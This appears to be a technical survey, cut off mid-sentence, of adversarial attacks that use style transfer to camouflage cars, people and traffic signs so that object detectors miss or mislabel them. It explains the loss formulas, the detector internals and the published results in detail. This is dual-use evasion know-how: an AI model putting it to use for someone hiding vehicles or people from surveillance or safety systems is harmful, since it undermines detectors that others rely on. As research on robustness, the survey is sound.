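# Style transfer as an adversarial attack on object detectors

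## Object detectors, adversarial changes and style transfer

Neural style transfer repaints a picture in the texture and colours of another picture while keeping its shapes. Phone apps such as Prisma use it to turn snapshots into imitation paintings. An object detector is a model that returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Someone can use style transfer to attack a detector by repainting an object so that the detector gets it wrong. The repainting must also pass for something ordinary, such as rust, old paint, foliage or a mural. Most published attacks of this kind hide objects. Far fewer create detections of absent objects or push a box off its target, so the evidence on those is thin.

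Given an image of a car parked across the street, a working detector returns one box around the car, with the label "car" and a confidence of perhaps 0.9.

### What a detector returns

A detector describes each box with four numbers, usually the two coordinates of a corner or the centre, plus a height and a width. It also gives the box a score for each class it can detect. Many designs add an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. Others use the class confidence for this, or include "background" as a class.

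The original YOLO detector shows how these numbers combine. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7-by-7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, for 98 candidates per image. They defined a box's confidence as the probability that it holds an object, multiplied by how well the box fits that object. The score for "car" is this confidence multiplied by the probability that the object is a car, given that there is an object. If any one of these factors is small, the score is small, which helps an attacker who wants the detector to miss the car.

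Nearly all candidate boxes are useless, and most detectors remove them with two filters. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes any other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the step on the remaining boxes. For the parked car, NMS reduces a dozen overlapping boxes to one.

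Both thresholds are adjustable settings. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, raised their face detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 before attacking it because they thought it reported faces too readily. A car whose score falls to 0.7 after a repaint is detected at the lower setting and missed at the higher one, so the success rate of a hiding attack depends partly on how the operator configures the detector.

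Detectors differ in where their candidate boxes come from. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object, then classify and refine each one. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. DETR uses a transformer (a network that relates all parts of its input to one another) to turn a fixed set of learned "object queries" directly into final boxes. ViTDet uses a transformer only to extract features and keeps the two-stage region proposals.

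These differences determine what an attacker can target. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes at each position of a grid, about 20,000 for a typical image. NMS cuts the resulting proposals to about 2,000, and as few as 300 go on to the second stage. If no proposal covers a car, the car never reaches the classifier. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) trained DETR with a one-to-one matching between queries and real objects, so each query settles on one object or on "no object". DETR therefore has no NMS, and attacks that work by defeating NMS don't apply to it. ViTDet also uses a transformer, but its proposals can be attacked because Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, attached the transformer to the standard heads of Mask R-CNN, a descendant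 of Faster R-CNN.

Most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, though YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu et al., 2026). Attack research lags behind these newer detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang et al., 2024) found that the usual targets were Faster R-CNN, SSD (another early one-stage detector) and YOLO versions 2 to 4.

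### IoU and AP50

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes agree: the area they share, divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The measure is more forgiving than it sounds. If a box has exactly the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction *d* of its width, then

IoU = (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*),

which falls to 0.5 only when *d* reaches one third. A box around a car seen side-on can slide by a third of the car's length and still meet the usual standard for a correct detection.

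AP50, average precision at an IoU of at least 0.5, builds on that standard. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) set out the calculation in *TIDE*, a toolkit for sorting detector errors. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object. Each real object can match only one detection, and every leftover detection is a false positive. The evaluator then ranks all detections in the test set by confidence and works down the list, computing the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the benchmark figure is its mean over all classes. Most such figures come from COCO, a dataset of 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft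 COCO*. COCO's main score averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loose boxes lower it more than they lower AP50.

A lower AP50 under attack means a stronger attack, but AP50 reflects the effects of some attacks better than others. A missed car lowers recall directly. A false car barely lowers AP50 if its confidence is below that of the real ones, because it is ranked after them and doesn't reduce the precision measured at their ranks. A box shifted by a quarter of the car's length (IoU 0.6) still counts as a correct detection, but one shifted by half the length (IoU 0.33) counts as a false positive and leaves the real car unmatched.

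Nguyen and colleagues ran two variants of one pixel-noise attack against YOLOv3. The variant for hiding objects cut mean average precision from 52.8 to 32.1, and the variant for fabricating them cut it to 38.3. Mean average precision is not a good measure of fabrication, so the smaller drop does not mean that fabrication is the weaker attack.

### The errors an attacker can seek

| Error | The parked car | Part of the output under attack |
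|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box survives the filters | Objectness or class score, pushed down; background score, pushed up |
| False detection | A second "car" appears on empty tarmac | Objectness or class score of an empty box, pushed up |
| Wrong class | The box fits, but the label is "boat" | Class scores, with a wrong class pushed above the right one |
| Shifted box | The label is "car", but the box covers the boot and some pavement | The four numbers that place the box |

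Bolya and colleagues use numerical thresholds to separate these errors. A box with the right label and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. A box with an IoU below 0.1 against every real object is a detection of background. Duplicates form their own class, and so do boxes with both the wrong label and the wrong location. These thresholds treat any shift that leaves the IoU above 0.5 as correct, which suits benchmarks better than machines that act on the box. In robotic grasping, their own example, even a slight misplacement can spoil the grip.

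An attacker can also cause the same errors less directly. One way is to suppress a two-stage detector's region proposals, so that the car is lost before classification. The Daedalus attack instead shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps many of them as false detections.

Attacks on object detectors in general are lopsided in the same way as the stylised ones. Of the 23 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tabulate, 11 have object vanishing among their outcomes and 3 have object fabrication. None has a shifted box as a separate outcome. Several disturb the box coordinates, but mostly to degrade the output in general, and Nguyen and colleagues classify one attack that shrinks boxes under vanishing.

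### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. To make one for an object detector, the attacker defines an adversarial loss, a number that falls as the detector gets closer to the desired error, and searches for the change to the image that minimizes it. The attacker usually limits the size of the change to keep it inconspicuous. At each step of the search, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find which way to change each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce the loss, and runs the detector again.

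That procedure needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the detector's gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and read the boxes that come back, or build the attack on a different detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Some published black-box attacks allow for 5,000 to 100,000 submissions, which the operator of a real system would probably notice. A no-box attacker uses no detector and might, for example, cover the car in a leaf pattern, expecting detectors to handle leafy cars badly.

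An attack's effect on a detector depends heavily on whether the attacker has access to that detector. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack against YOLOv3 on 500 COCO images. It reduced YOLOv3's mean average precision by 22.8% when it was built using YOLOv3 itself, but by only 5.1% on average when it was built using each of six other detectors in turn.

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and its results do not necessarily apply to object detectors. A detector selects its own boxes, rescales their contents, and may use pixels outside a box to label it. Lu and colleagues point to altered stop signs that fooled a classifier when other researchers cropped the images to the signs by hand. Faster R-CNN reliably detected the same signs in uncropped scenes.

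### Noise, patches and repainted surfaces

Pixel noise changes the whole image by amounts too small to notice, such as at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels. It suits an attacker who can edit the image file. A patch is a bounded area, usually a rectangle, in which the attacker may use any colours, such as a printed sticker on a car door. Repainting lets the attacker make large changes to every visible panel of the car. A limit on the size of the change makes little sense here, and the practical constraint is whether the result looks like something that could plausibly be on a car.

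Early experiments by Lu and colleagues show why noise is of little use against a camera in the street. Tiny changes to individual photographs made Faster R-CNN miss the stop sign in all 10 images, but halving the resolution and scaling the images back up restored all 10 detections. In a street photograph, changes in distance, angle and light alter a pattern more than this resizing does.

To get a pattern that held up in videos from an approaching camera, they had to accept large alterations that a passer-by could easily see. These survived the resampling, after which the detector found only 8 of 110 signs. Then they printed three patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. The most extreme pattern cut detections to 78 of 209, against 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. One of the two milder patterns didn't reduce detections, with 121 of 185 against 109 of 187 for the ordinary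 sign. The ordinary sign was also smaller than the altered one, so the comparison is rough, but the direction is clear enough.

### Style transfer and its appeal to attackers

By 2001, programs could copy texture from one image to another by stitching together small pieces of the source. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge replaced the stitching with a neural network, in a method they posted in 2015 and published at a major vision conference in 2016. They used VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, without changing it. They described a picture's content and style using the network's internal features. Content is the features at each position, which capture shapes and layout. Style is the statistics of the features regardless of position, recorded in a table called the Gram matrix, which capture texture and colour. Starting from a noisy copy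 of a photograph, they adjusted the pixels over many small steps until the content matched the photograph and the style matched a painting.

With the parked car as the content image and a sheet of corroded steel as the style image, this method keeps the car's outline, windows and door seams in place and makes its panels look rusted.

The original procedure took minutes per image. In 2016 Justin Johnson, Alexandre Alahi and Fei-Fei Li trained a separate network to apply one fixed style in a single pass, roughly a thousand times faster, and by 2017 other researchers had built networks that could apply many styles. Diffusion models work differently, by learning to turn noise into pictures in stages. To edit a photograph, the user adds some noise to it and has the model remove the noise, guided by a text prompt ("a rusty car") or a reference image. The results can look more like real photographs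 than those of the older methods, but the model may change shapes as well as surfaces, so it takes extra care to ensure that the edited picture still shows the same car.

The 2016 method appeals to attackers partly because, like an adversarial attack, it adjusts pixels step by step to reduce a loss. An attacker can therefore combine the two by adding an adversarial loss to the style and content losses.

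The other part is camouflage. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced AdvCam, a stylised attack on classifiers, argues that cameras fail to capture small perturbations and that large ones tend to look unrealistic, but that a natural style might hide a large one. On the parked car, the camera loses the noise before the image reaches the detector. A garish sticker on the door survives but attracts attention. Rust also survives, and it looks normal on an old hatchback, though it might stand out on a new one.

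Whether this works on a detector has to be tested. The style loss and the adversarial loss favor different changes to the same pixels, so keeping the pattern close to real rust limits how much it can mislead the detector. Rust could also hide a car without any adversarial loss, because few cars in a detector's training photographs are that rusty.

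## The feature losses that measure style and content

To make a parked car look rusty and also go undetected, an attacker needs a single number to minimise. Most stylised attacks build it from the same few parts:

total loss = style loss + content loss + smoothness loss + λ × adversarial loss

Duan and colleagues used this formula for AdvCam, and later attacks on detectors use the same basic form with added terms. The style loss falls as the car's panels approach the texture and colours of the corroded steel. The content loss falls as the panels' features approach those of the original car at each position. The smoothness loss falls as neighbouring pixels become more alike. The adversarial loss pushes the detector towards the desired error.

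AdvCam adjusts the pixels of one image at a time, but the same kinds of loss can train a network that produces altered images directly. In *Aesthetic Yet Customizable Adversarial Patches Towards Physical Attacks*, Wei, Yu and colleagues train a network that turns a cartoon into a printable patch, which they call an ACAP, for hiding people from YOLOv2. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) repaint whole vehicles with a diffusion model, which they steer by training an add-on network called ControlNet.

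The weight λ sets how much camouflage the attacker will give up for a stronger attack. Duan and colleagues kept the other weights fixed and raised λ from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded. Such values mean little by themselves because the loss terms differ in scale. Fang and colleagues gave their adversarial loss a weight of 1 and the term that preserves the vehicle's structure a weight of 4 to 10.

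A mask confines the changes. It is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the pixels the attacker may alter, and after each step

new image = mask × altered image + (1 − mask) × original image,

so the road and the sky keep their original pixels. Fang and colleagues paste the repainted vehicle back into the real photograph before they run the detector. The adversarial loss therefore cannot fall because of some change to the background that nobody could paint onto a car.

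Only the adversarial loss involves the model under attack. AdvCam lowers a classifier's log-probability for the correct class and, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, raises that label's log-probability. Wei and colleagues minimise YOLOv2's objectness score instead. Fang and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss that falls as the detector gives the vehicle a higher probability of being "background". A loss on the four box coordinates would be used to shift the predicted box.

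### The pretrained network and its layers

The style and content losses are usually computed with VGG, the object-recognition network used in the original style transfer method. Each VGG layer applies a set of filters to the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. Early filters respond to edges and colours a few pixels across, and later ones respond to larger and more complex structures. VGG need not resemble the target detector, so an attacker can compute the style and content losses without any access to the detector, and needs white-box access only for the adversarial loss.

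Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, took the content loss from a fairly deep layer, the second convolution in VGG-19's fourth block:

content loss = ½ Σ (*F*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *F*ᵢⱼ is the response of channel *i* at position *j* in the altered image, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the same response in the original. The layer's depth determines how much detail the loss preserves. When they reconstructed a photograph from the features of an early layer alone, they recovered its pixels almost perfectly, but from deeper layers they recovered only the objects and their layout. A content loss on an early layer would therefore preserve the car's paint as well as its shape, which would prevent the attack from adding rust.

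They used the first convolution in each of the five blocks for style, with equal weights. Wei and colleagues chose four layers of the smaller VGG-16 for style and one of those four for content. Duan and colleagues are less clear, because they define the style loss over all convolutional layers but say their experiments used the layers of an earlier photo style transfer method. Anyone repeating the work would have to check their code.

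The content image also differs between attacks. AdvCam uses the object under attack, while ACAP uses the cartoon, so ACAP's content loss keeps the cartoon recognisable and does not involve the person wearing it. Duan and colleagues treat the content loss as optional where the masked region has no distinct content, such as a bare stretch of door. In their comparisons, it helped to preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp.

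### Gram matrices

AdvCam and ACAP both measure style with the Gram matrix that Gatys and colleagues introduced. For channels *i* and *j*, its entry is

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ,

the product of the two channels' responses at each position *k*, summed over all positions. The entry is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. Papers often call these entries correlations, although the formula doesn't subtract the channel means.

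For example, a layer might have two channels and a region might have four positions. Channel 1 might respond to orange patches and channel 2 to dark pits.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (orange) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 2 (pits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying channel 1 by itself gives 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6, and multiplying channel 2 by itself also gives 6. Multiplying the two channels together gives 0 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The Gram matrix therefore has the rows (6, 5) and (5, 6).

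Now suppose the corroded steel has a Gram matrix with rows (6, 1) and (1, 6). It has as much orange and as many pits, but they rarely appear in the same place. The two matrices differ by 4 in two entries, so the squared distance between them is 16 + 16 = 32. Gatys and colleagues divide this by 4N²M², where N is the number of channels and M is the number of positions. Here that is 256, which gives a loss of 0.125 for this layer. They then take a weighted sum over the layers. To lower this loss, the attacker would have to separate the pits from the orange patches.

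Rearranging the features across positions doesn't change the style loss. If the four pairs of values swap positions, the channels might become (2, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 1). The sums contain the same products in a different order, so the Gram matrix is still (6, 5) and (5, 6), and the distance to the steel is still 32.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that the squared distance between two Gram matrices is, up to a constant, the maximum mean discrepancy with the kernel (*x*·*y*)². The maximum mean discrepancy is a known statistic for testing whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Here, each sample is the list of all channels' responses at one position, so a 14-by-14 layer supplies 196 samples. Their order does not affect the result.

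The Gram matrix also misses some differences between the two sets of samples. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that reversing the sign of every feature leaves the matrix unchanged. This hardly matters in the standard VGG, where the usual style layers set negative responses to zero. It may matter in a version with batch normalisation, which centres the features on zero and gives noticeably worse style transfer. *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis* (2020) proposes a loss that captures the full distribution. It projects the samples onto many directions, sorts the projected values and compares the sorted lists. An attacker who used this loss would get a closer match to the steel, but sorting also discards positions, so the loss would still not constrain the arrangement.

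### Channel means and deviations

A measure that takes less computation keeps only two numbers per channel, the mean and standard deviation of the response over all positions. According to *Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018), these two numbers allowed style transfer networks to handle more than one style. One network covered 32 styles by giving each channel a different mean and standard deviation for each style, and later networks took the two numbers from any image the user supplied.

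In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) built an attack on image classifiers from this measure. Their style loss adds up the distances between the two images' channel means and between their channel standard deviations over several VGG-19 layers. They use this loss only to train a decoder, a network that turns features back into an image. They train it on pairs of images from the same class, assuming that two pictures of a spaniel, for example, differ mainly in style. The decoder learns to produce an image with the content of one and the style of the other.

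The attack then alters the features of a single image. For each channel with mean *μ*, it replaces every response *B* with

*s* (*B* − *μ*) + *m μ*,

and searches for the factors *s* and *m* that make the classifier fail while the decoder still reproduces the altered features faithfully. Each channel has its own two factors. Xu and colleagues keep them between 2/3 and 1.5, or between 1/2 and 2 when they want a particular wrong label. Applied to channel 1 in the example, which has a mean of 1, the factors *s* = 1 and *m* = 1.5 turn (1, 0, 2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5). The peak and the trough stay where they were. In a variant, the attacker supplies several style images and the search mixes their means and deviations.

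On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they attacked a classifier already hardened against pixel noise. It labelled 77.8% of clean images correctly, 41.4% under a standard pixel-noise attack and 7.1% under the style attack. Accuracy was 77.4% when the images passed through the decoder with no change of style, so the decoder did not cause the drop. The comparison with pixel noise is uneven because noise attacks must keep the change to every pixel small, and the style attack has no such limit. In four of their examples from a larger dataset, the largest change to a pixel ranged from 121 to 192 of the 255 brightness levels.

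The changes were still hard to spot. Xu and colleagues showed 110 people each original image beside its altered version for three seconds and asked which looked realistic. Participants chose the altered version 41.9% of the time on average, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. None of these experiments involved an object detector.

### Averages over a region

Fang and colleagues use a simpler statistic still. Their diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed form of the image called the latent. They run the latent through a VGG-type classifier that other researchers had trained on latents, and average each channel over the vehicle and over the reference area:

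style loss = Σ over layers of | average features of vehicle − average features of reference area |

The vehicle and the reference area have different shapes and positions, and may come from different images, so subtracting their features position by position would make no sense. Working on latents saves memory. The classifier was trained partly on images with random pieces cut out, which should make it more reliable on masked regions. Fang and colleagues apply each mask to both the image and its latent, because blank pixels don't necessarily produce a blank latent.

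Li and colleagues had already tested comparing average features in ordinary style transfer. One of their alternatives to the Gram matrix compared only the mean features, and it produced comparable pictures with less computation. The textures differed in deep layers, where matching the means produced thick strokes and matching Gram matrices produced finer grain.

The example with two channels shows what each measure registers in a single layer:

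| Change to the texture | Gram matrix | Means and deviations | Regional averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move features to other positions, pairs kept together | No change | No change | No change |
| Shuffle channel 2 alone, to (1, 2, 0, 1) | Shared entry falls from 5 to 2 | No change | No change |
| Flatten both channels to (1, 1, 1, 1) | All entries become 4 | Deviations fall from 0.71 to 0 | No change |
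| Reverse every sign | No change | Means go from 1 to −1 | Averages go from 1 to −1 |

The Gram matrix is the only one of the three measures that records which features occur together. But its diagonal mixes the mean and the deviation. For channel 1, the diagonal entry of 6 is four times the sum of the squared mean (1) and the variance (0.5). The regional average discards the most information in any one layer, but real attacks combine several layers. Flattening the pits would also weaken the channels that respond to edges, lowering their averages.

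### The freedom left to the adversarial loss

None of the three measures changes when features swap positions. A style loss therefore controls which textures appear on the car and in what amounts, but not how they are arranged. Many arrangements of rust on a door match the steel equally well, and the adversarial loss favours those that most reduce the detector's score. The resulting pattern can look like ordinary rust even though it was optimised against a particular detector.

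An attacker cannot rearrange VGG features freely, because they cover overlapping windows of pixels. Gatys and colleagues found that matching deeper layers preserved larger structures from the style image, so a style loss constrains the pattern inside a rust patch more than the placement of the patches. The content loss restricts the arrangement further, since it compares features position by position. The attacker has the most freedom to arrange the patches on a bare panel with no content loss.

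An attacker can also raise λ and accept a worse match to the steel. Duan and colleagues report the combined effect of rearranging the texture and departing from it, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

Xu and colleagues' attack instead preserves the arrangement within each channel and searches over the style statistics, within fixed bounds. The attacker therefore cannot choose a look such as rust, except in the variant that mixes supplied styles.

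### Terms for printing and photographing

The remaining terms narrow the search to patterns that survive outside the computer or look right to people. The smoothness loss, also known as total variation, compares each pixel with the one below it and the one beside it. AdvCam and ACAP both use

smoothness loss = Σ √(*a*² + *b*²),

where *a* and *b* are the two differences. A pixel that differs from its neighbours by 3 and 4 levels adds 5 to the loss, while a pixel in a flat area adds nothing. The term discourages speckle, which a printer or a distant camera tends to blur away. Duan and colleagues found that it improved the look of their images only slightly, but they still recommend it for physical attacks because earlier work on face recognition found that it made printed patterns more robust. Rust is itself speckled, so too heavy a weight would smooth away the texture that the style loss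 is meant to create.

Wei and colleagues add a printability score, which sums the distance from each pixel in the patch to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. If the attack depends on a vivid orange that prints as brown, the score penalises that orange during the search, while the optimiser can still replace it with another colour.

Attackers also compute the adversarial loss on altered copies of the pattern, to imitate changes in viewpoint and light. Wei and colleagues rotate and rescale their patches and add noise before pasting them onto photographs of people. AdvCam rotates, resizes and recolours the pattern, places it on random backgrounds and minimises the loss for the worst case. An attack that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones, but fewer patterns meet this requirement.

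### Terms for structure and colour

Because Fang and colleagues use a diffusion model, they need to take care to preserve the vehicle's structure. They convert the image to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A and B). Their structure loss is the squared difference in lightness between the original and the repainted vehicle, averaged over the vehicle's pixels. It serves as a content loss but uses no VGG features. When they removed it, the vehicles were badly distorted.

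Lightness is an imperfect stand-in for shape because it also depends on illumination, material and texture, so the structure loss can conflict with the style loss. For example, a white car that has to keep its lightness can turn orange but cannot take on the dark brown of old rust. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' comparisons, in which the hues of the repainted vehicles closely matched the reference areas but shading and saturation could differ.

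The network first learns to repaint vehicles without an adversarial loss, which is added in a second stage of training. When the two stages were combined, the half-trained network often painted something other than a vehicle in the vehicle's place. The detector correctly found no vehicle there, so the adversarial loss fell even though the attack had not succeeded.

The second stage brought a problem of its own. The network shifted the vehicles' colours slightly, in ways that lowered the adversarial loss while the style loss stayed nearly constant. This is direct evidence that an adversarial loss can exploit what a style loss leaves open, although here the slack was in colour and not in arrangement. Fang and colleagues responded with a colour-consistency loss:

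colour-consistency loss = average over the vehicle of (AB now − AB after the first stage)²

The colour-drift term compares the current network's output with that of a frozen copy of the first-stage network, pixel by pixel, in the A and B channels. The paper's example images show less colour drift with the term than without it, but the paper gives no measurement of the drift.

Together, the structure and colour-consistency losses give every pixel of the vehicle a target lightness and colour, so the attack has much less freedom to rearrange the texture than AdvCam has on a bare panel. The adversarial loss presumably works mainly through small deviations from these targets, which the other losses penalise only lightly, but the attack still greatly reduces detection.

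### Taking the style from the surroundings

In one version of their attack, Fang and colleagues take the style reference from a band of pixels around the vehicle instead of a separate picture, so a car on grass takes on the look of grass. They add a background loss that trains the network to reproduce the surroundings as well, which helps it match their colour and light. They then replace the generated background with the real one. The method suits aerial images better than street scenes, where the band around a car may include a distant building and some sky.

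Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, apply the idea to traffic signs. Their patch is a thin ring along the sign's edge that leaves the number or symbol uncovered. The ring is 4% as wide as the image and covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. The style target is the Gram matrix of a ring-shaped background region in the same photograph, so the patch imitates that background.

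Their objective has three parts:

total loss = adversarial loss + colour loss + gate × texture loss

The colour loss penalises extreme pixel values, excessive saturation and any gap above 12 between the average LAB colours of the patch and the background. On the cited scale, gaps of 10 or more are clearly noticeable, so the limit still permits a visible mismatch. The texture loss combines the Gram distance with a smoothness term and a comparison of spatial frequencies, which measures how much fine and coarse detail each region contains. The frequency term compares the strength of each frequency but not its phase, so it too leaves some freedom in where the details go.

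The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the colour gap. It is about 0.02 at a gap of 13, 0.5 at 12 and about 0.98 at 11, so the texture loss has almost no effect until the colours are close. Ji and colleagues reason that people overlook a mismatch in texture while the colours clash, and that enforcing texture too early would make it harder to find the right colour. They also phase in the texture terms over the first 600 training steps, so that early training favours the adversarial loss.

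Ji and colleagues tested the patches on four sign classifiers, using 265 images. At the best point in training, the attack succeeded on 80% to 92% of the images, depending on the classifier. They then chose the altered signs that had transferred best, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The printed signs fooled the classifier used to build them 78.3% of the time and the other three 43.3% to 51.7%. The researchers cropped each photograph before classifying it, so the test does not show whether a detector would still have found the sign.

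## Stylised attacks that hide objects

A hiding attack makes an object detector miss an object. The attack on the parked car succeeds if no "car" box survives the confidence threshold and NMS, and a passer-by sees an old, very rusty car. The style and content losses serve the same purpose whichever error the attacker wants, so only the adversarial loss is specific to hiding. Its form depends on how the detector represents an empty region.

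### Objectness and the background label

Suppose YOLOv3's best box on a car has an objectness of 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.86. If the attacker lowers the objectness to 0.2, the score drops to 0.19 and the confidence threshold removes the box, even though the detector would still classify its contents as a car. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes the usual way to train an unstylised patch. The attacker freezes the detector's weights, pastes the patch onto objects in a set of training images, runs the images through the detector and updates the patch to reduce the loss, which is the objectness of the target class.

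Suppressing one box is not enough. NMS deletes the duplicates around the car only because a stronger box is there, so if the attack removes the strongest box, the runner-up takes its place. Many attacks therefore use the highest score among the boxes as the loss. Once the leading box falls behind another, the loss switches to the new leader, and the search works its way down the list. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, use a version that also includes the fit of the box:

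*s* = IoU with the true box × objectness × class probability

adversarial loss = −log(1 − highest *s*)

The IoU factor keeps the search on boxes that cover the car. The logarithm penalises confident detections most heavily, with a loss of 2.3 when *s* is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.1.

The second stage of Faster R-CNN has no objectness score. It divides each proposal's probability among the classes and a "background" label, so the attacker can use

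adversarial loss = −log(probability of "background").

Raising the "background" score reduces the total score left for object labels. Suppose a proposal gets 0.90 for "car", 0.05 for "truck" and 0.05 for "background". An attack that only lowers "car" might change these scores to 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the detector would still report a vehicle in the right place. If "background" rises to 0.90 instead, the object labels share the remaining 0.10. *ACTIVE* (2023), which presents an unstylised texture for whole vehicles, describes the same problem with losses that target a single class and addresses it by lowering the scores of all valid classes at once.

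Under AP50 for cars, a car counts as missed whether the detector labels it "truck" or draws no box around it. A large fall in AP50 therefore shows that the detector no longer identifies cars as cars, which is a slightly weaker result than showing that it detects nothing there.

### AdvCam and the step to detectors

Duan and colleagues combined the style and adversarial losses in AdvCam, but they attacked VGG-19 classifiers and left object detection to future work. In one test they tried to make the classifier give each of 150 photographs a particular wrong label, such as "entertainment center" for a mailbox. AdvCam succeeded on 122 of them, slightly fewer than the 132 for pixel noise of at most 16 brightness levels and more than the 101 for a conspicuous round patch. Enlarging the altered region raised the success rate by up to 40%, while increasing λ, the weight on the adversarial loss,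 raised it by up to 20%.

Hiding a car from a detector is harder than making a classifier mislabel it. To fool a classifier, the attacker only has to make another label score higher than the right one. A detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for the car, at different sizes and offsets, and the attack fails if the detector keeps even one of them. The attacker can replace the classifier's loss with either of the detector losses above and leave the rest of AdvCam's formula unchanged, but AdvCam's success rates against classifiers do not carry over to detectors.

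Duan and colleagues also hid some of their patterns beside the object. Altered posters on a wall made the classifier label a parked minivan "traffic light". *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing* applies a similar idea to object detectors for aerial images. It changes the objects' surroundings, using one term to keep the altered background close to the local style and another to keep it similar to the background as a whole.

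### Patches made of cartoons and rust

ACAP, the patch generator of Wei and colleagues, is a stylised attack designed from the start to target a detector. It turns a cartoon into a patch using a U-Net, a network that compresses an image to a small code and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The cartoon alone gives the network little material for an adversarial pattern, so Wei and colleagues attach a block of noise to the compressed code and train it along with the network's weights. The output is a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, which they paste onto people in photographs before running YOLOv2. Each network learns one art style. Once trained, it produces a patch in a single pass, whereas earlier methods had to run a new search for every patch.

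Wei and colleagues trained on 614 photographs from INRIAPerson, a dataset of standing and walking people, and tested on the other 288. Their featured patch cut YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 45.92%. A patch of random noise only cut it to 94.58%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. The 100% baseline suggests that they scored the attack against YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean photographs, since no detector of that generation finds every person. If so, the figure measures how many of the original detections remain and excludes people YOLOv2 had already missed.

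An unstylised patch from earlier work did better, with 25.53% against ACAP's 46.57%. Wei and colleagues took the 25.53% from the literature, then tested the same patch on randomly rescaled photographs. There it did worse than ACAP, with 67.02% against 50.75%. ACAP's training had included rescaled photographs and the older patch's had not, so this result shows the value of that training and is only weak evidence about style.

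The choice of style made a large difference. Wei and colleagues trained a network for each of six styles and gave each network the same five cartoons.

| Style | Saturation | Colourfulness | Average precision under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 97 | 68 | 45.94 |
| Color | 110 | 62 | 49.07 |
| Candy | – | – | 57.59 |
| SNight | 121 | 58 | 60.27 |
| Feathers | 64 | 54 | 71.06 |
| Mosaic | 66 | 47 | 77.84 |

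The mean over the six styles is about 60%, so the headline 45.92% comes from the strong end of the range. Wei and colleagues conclude that saturated, richly coloured styles attack better. Their numbers support the link with colourfulness but not the one with saturation. Among the five styles with both measurements, the order by colourfulness matches the order by attack strength, but SNight has the highest saturation and is only a middling attack. The comparison also keeps the weight of the adversarial loss fixed, and Wei and colleagues note that Feathers needs a larger weight to work well, so some of the gap between styles may come from tuning. If colourfulness does matter, camouflage styles such as rust, sand and dead leaves would be at a disadvantage because they are not colourful.

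*Rust-Style Patch* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a rust style to attack detectors for aerial and satellite images as well as ordinary photographs. To keep the patch small, the attack places it on the most vulnerable part of the object and uses a preset threshold to limit how much of that part it may cover. An attention method finds this part by estimating how much each region contributes to the detector's output. The attack then fills the patch with a rust texture optimised to look natural and hide the object.

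The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time on photographs from COCO and 78.2% of the time on NWPU VHR-10, a dataset of aerial and satellite images. Size had an abrupt effect:

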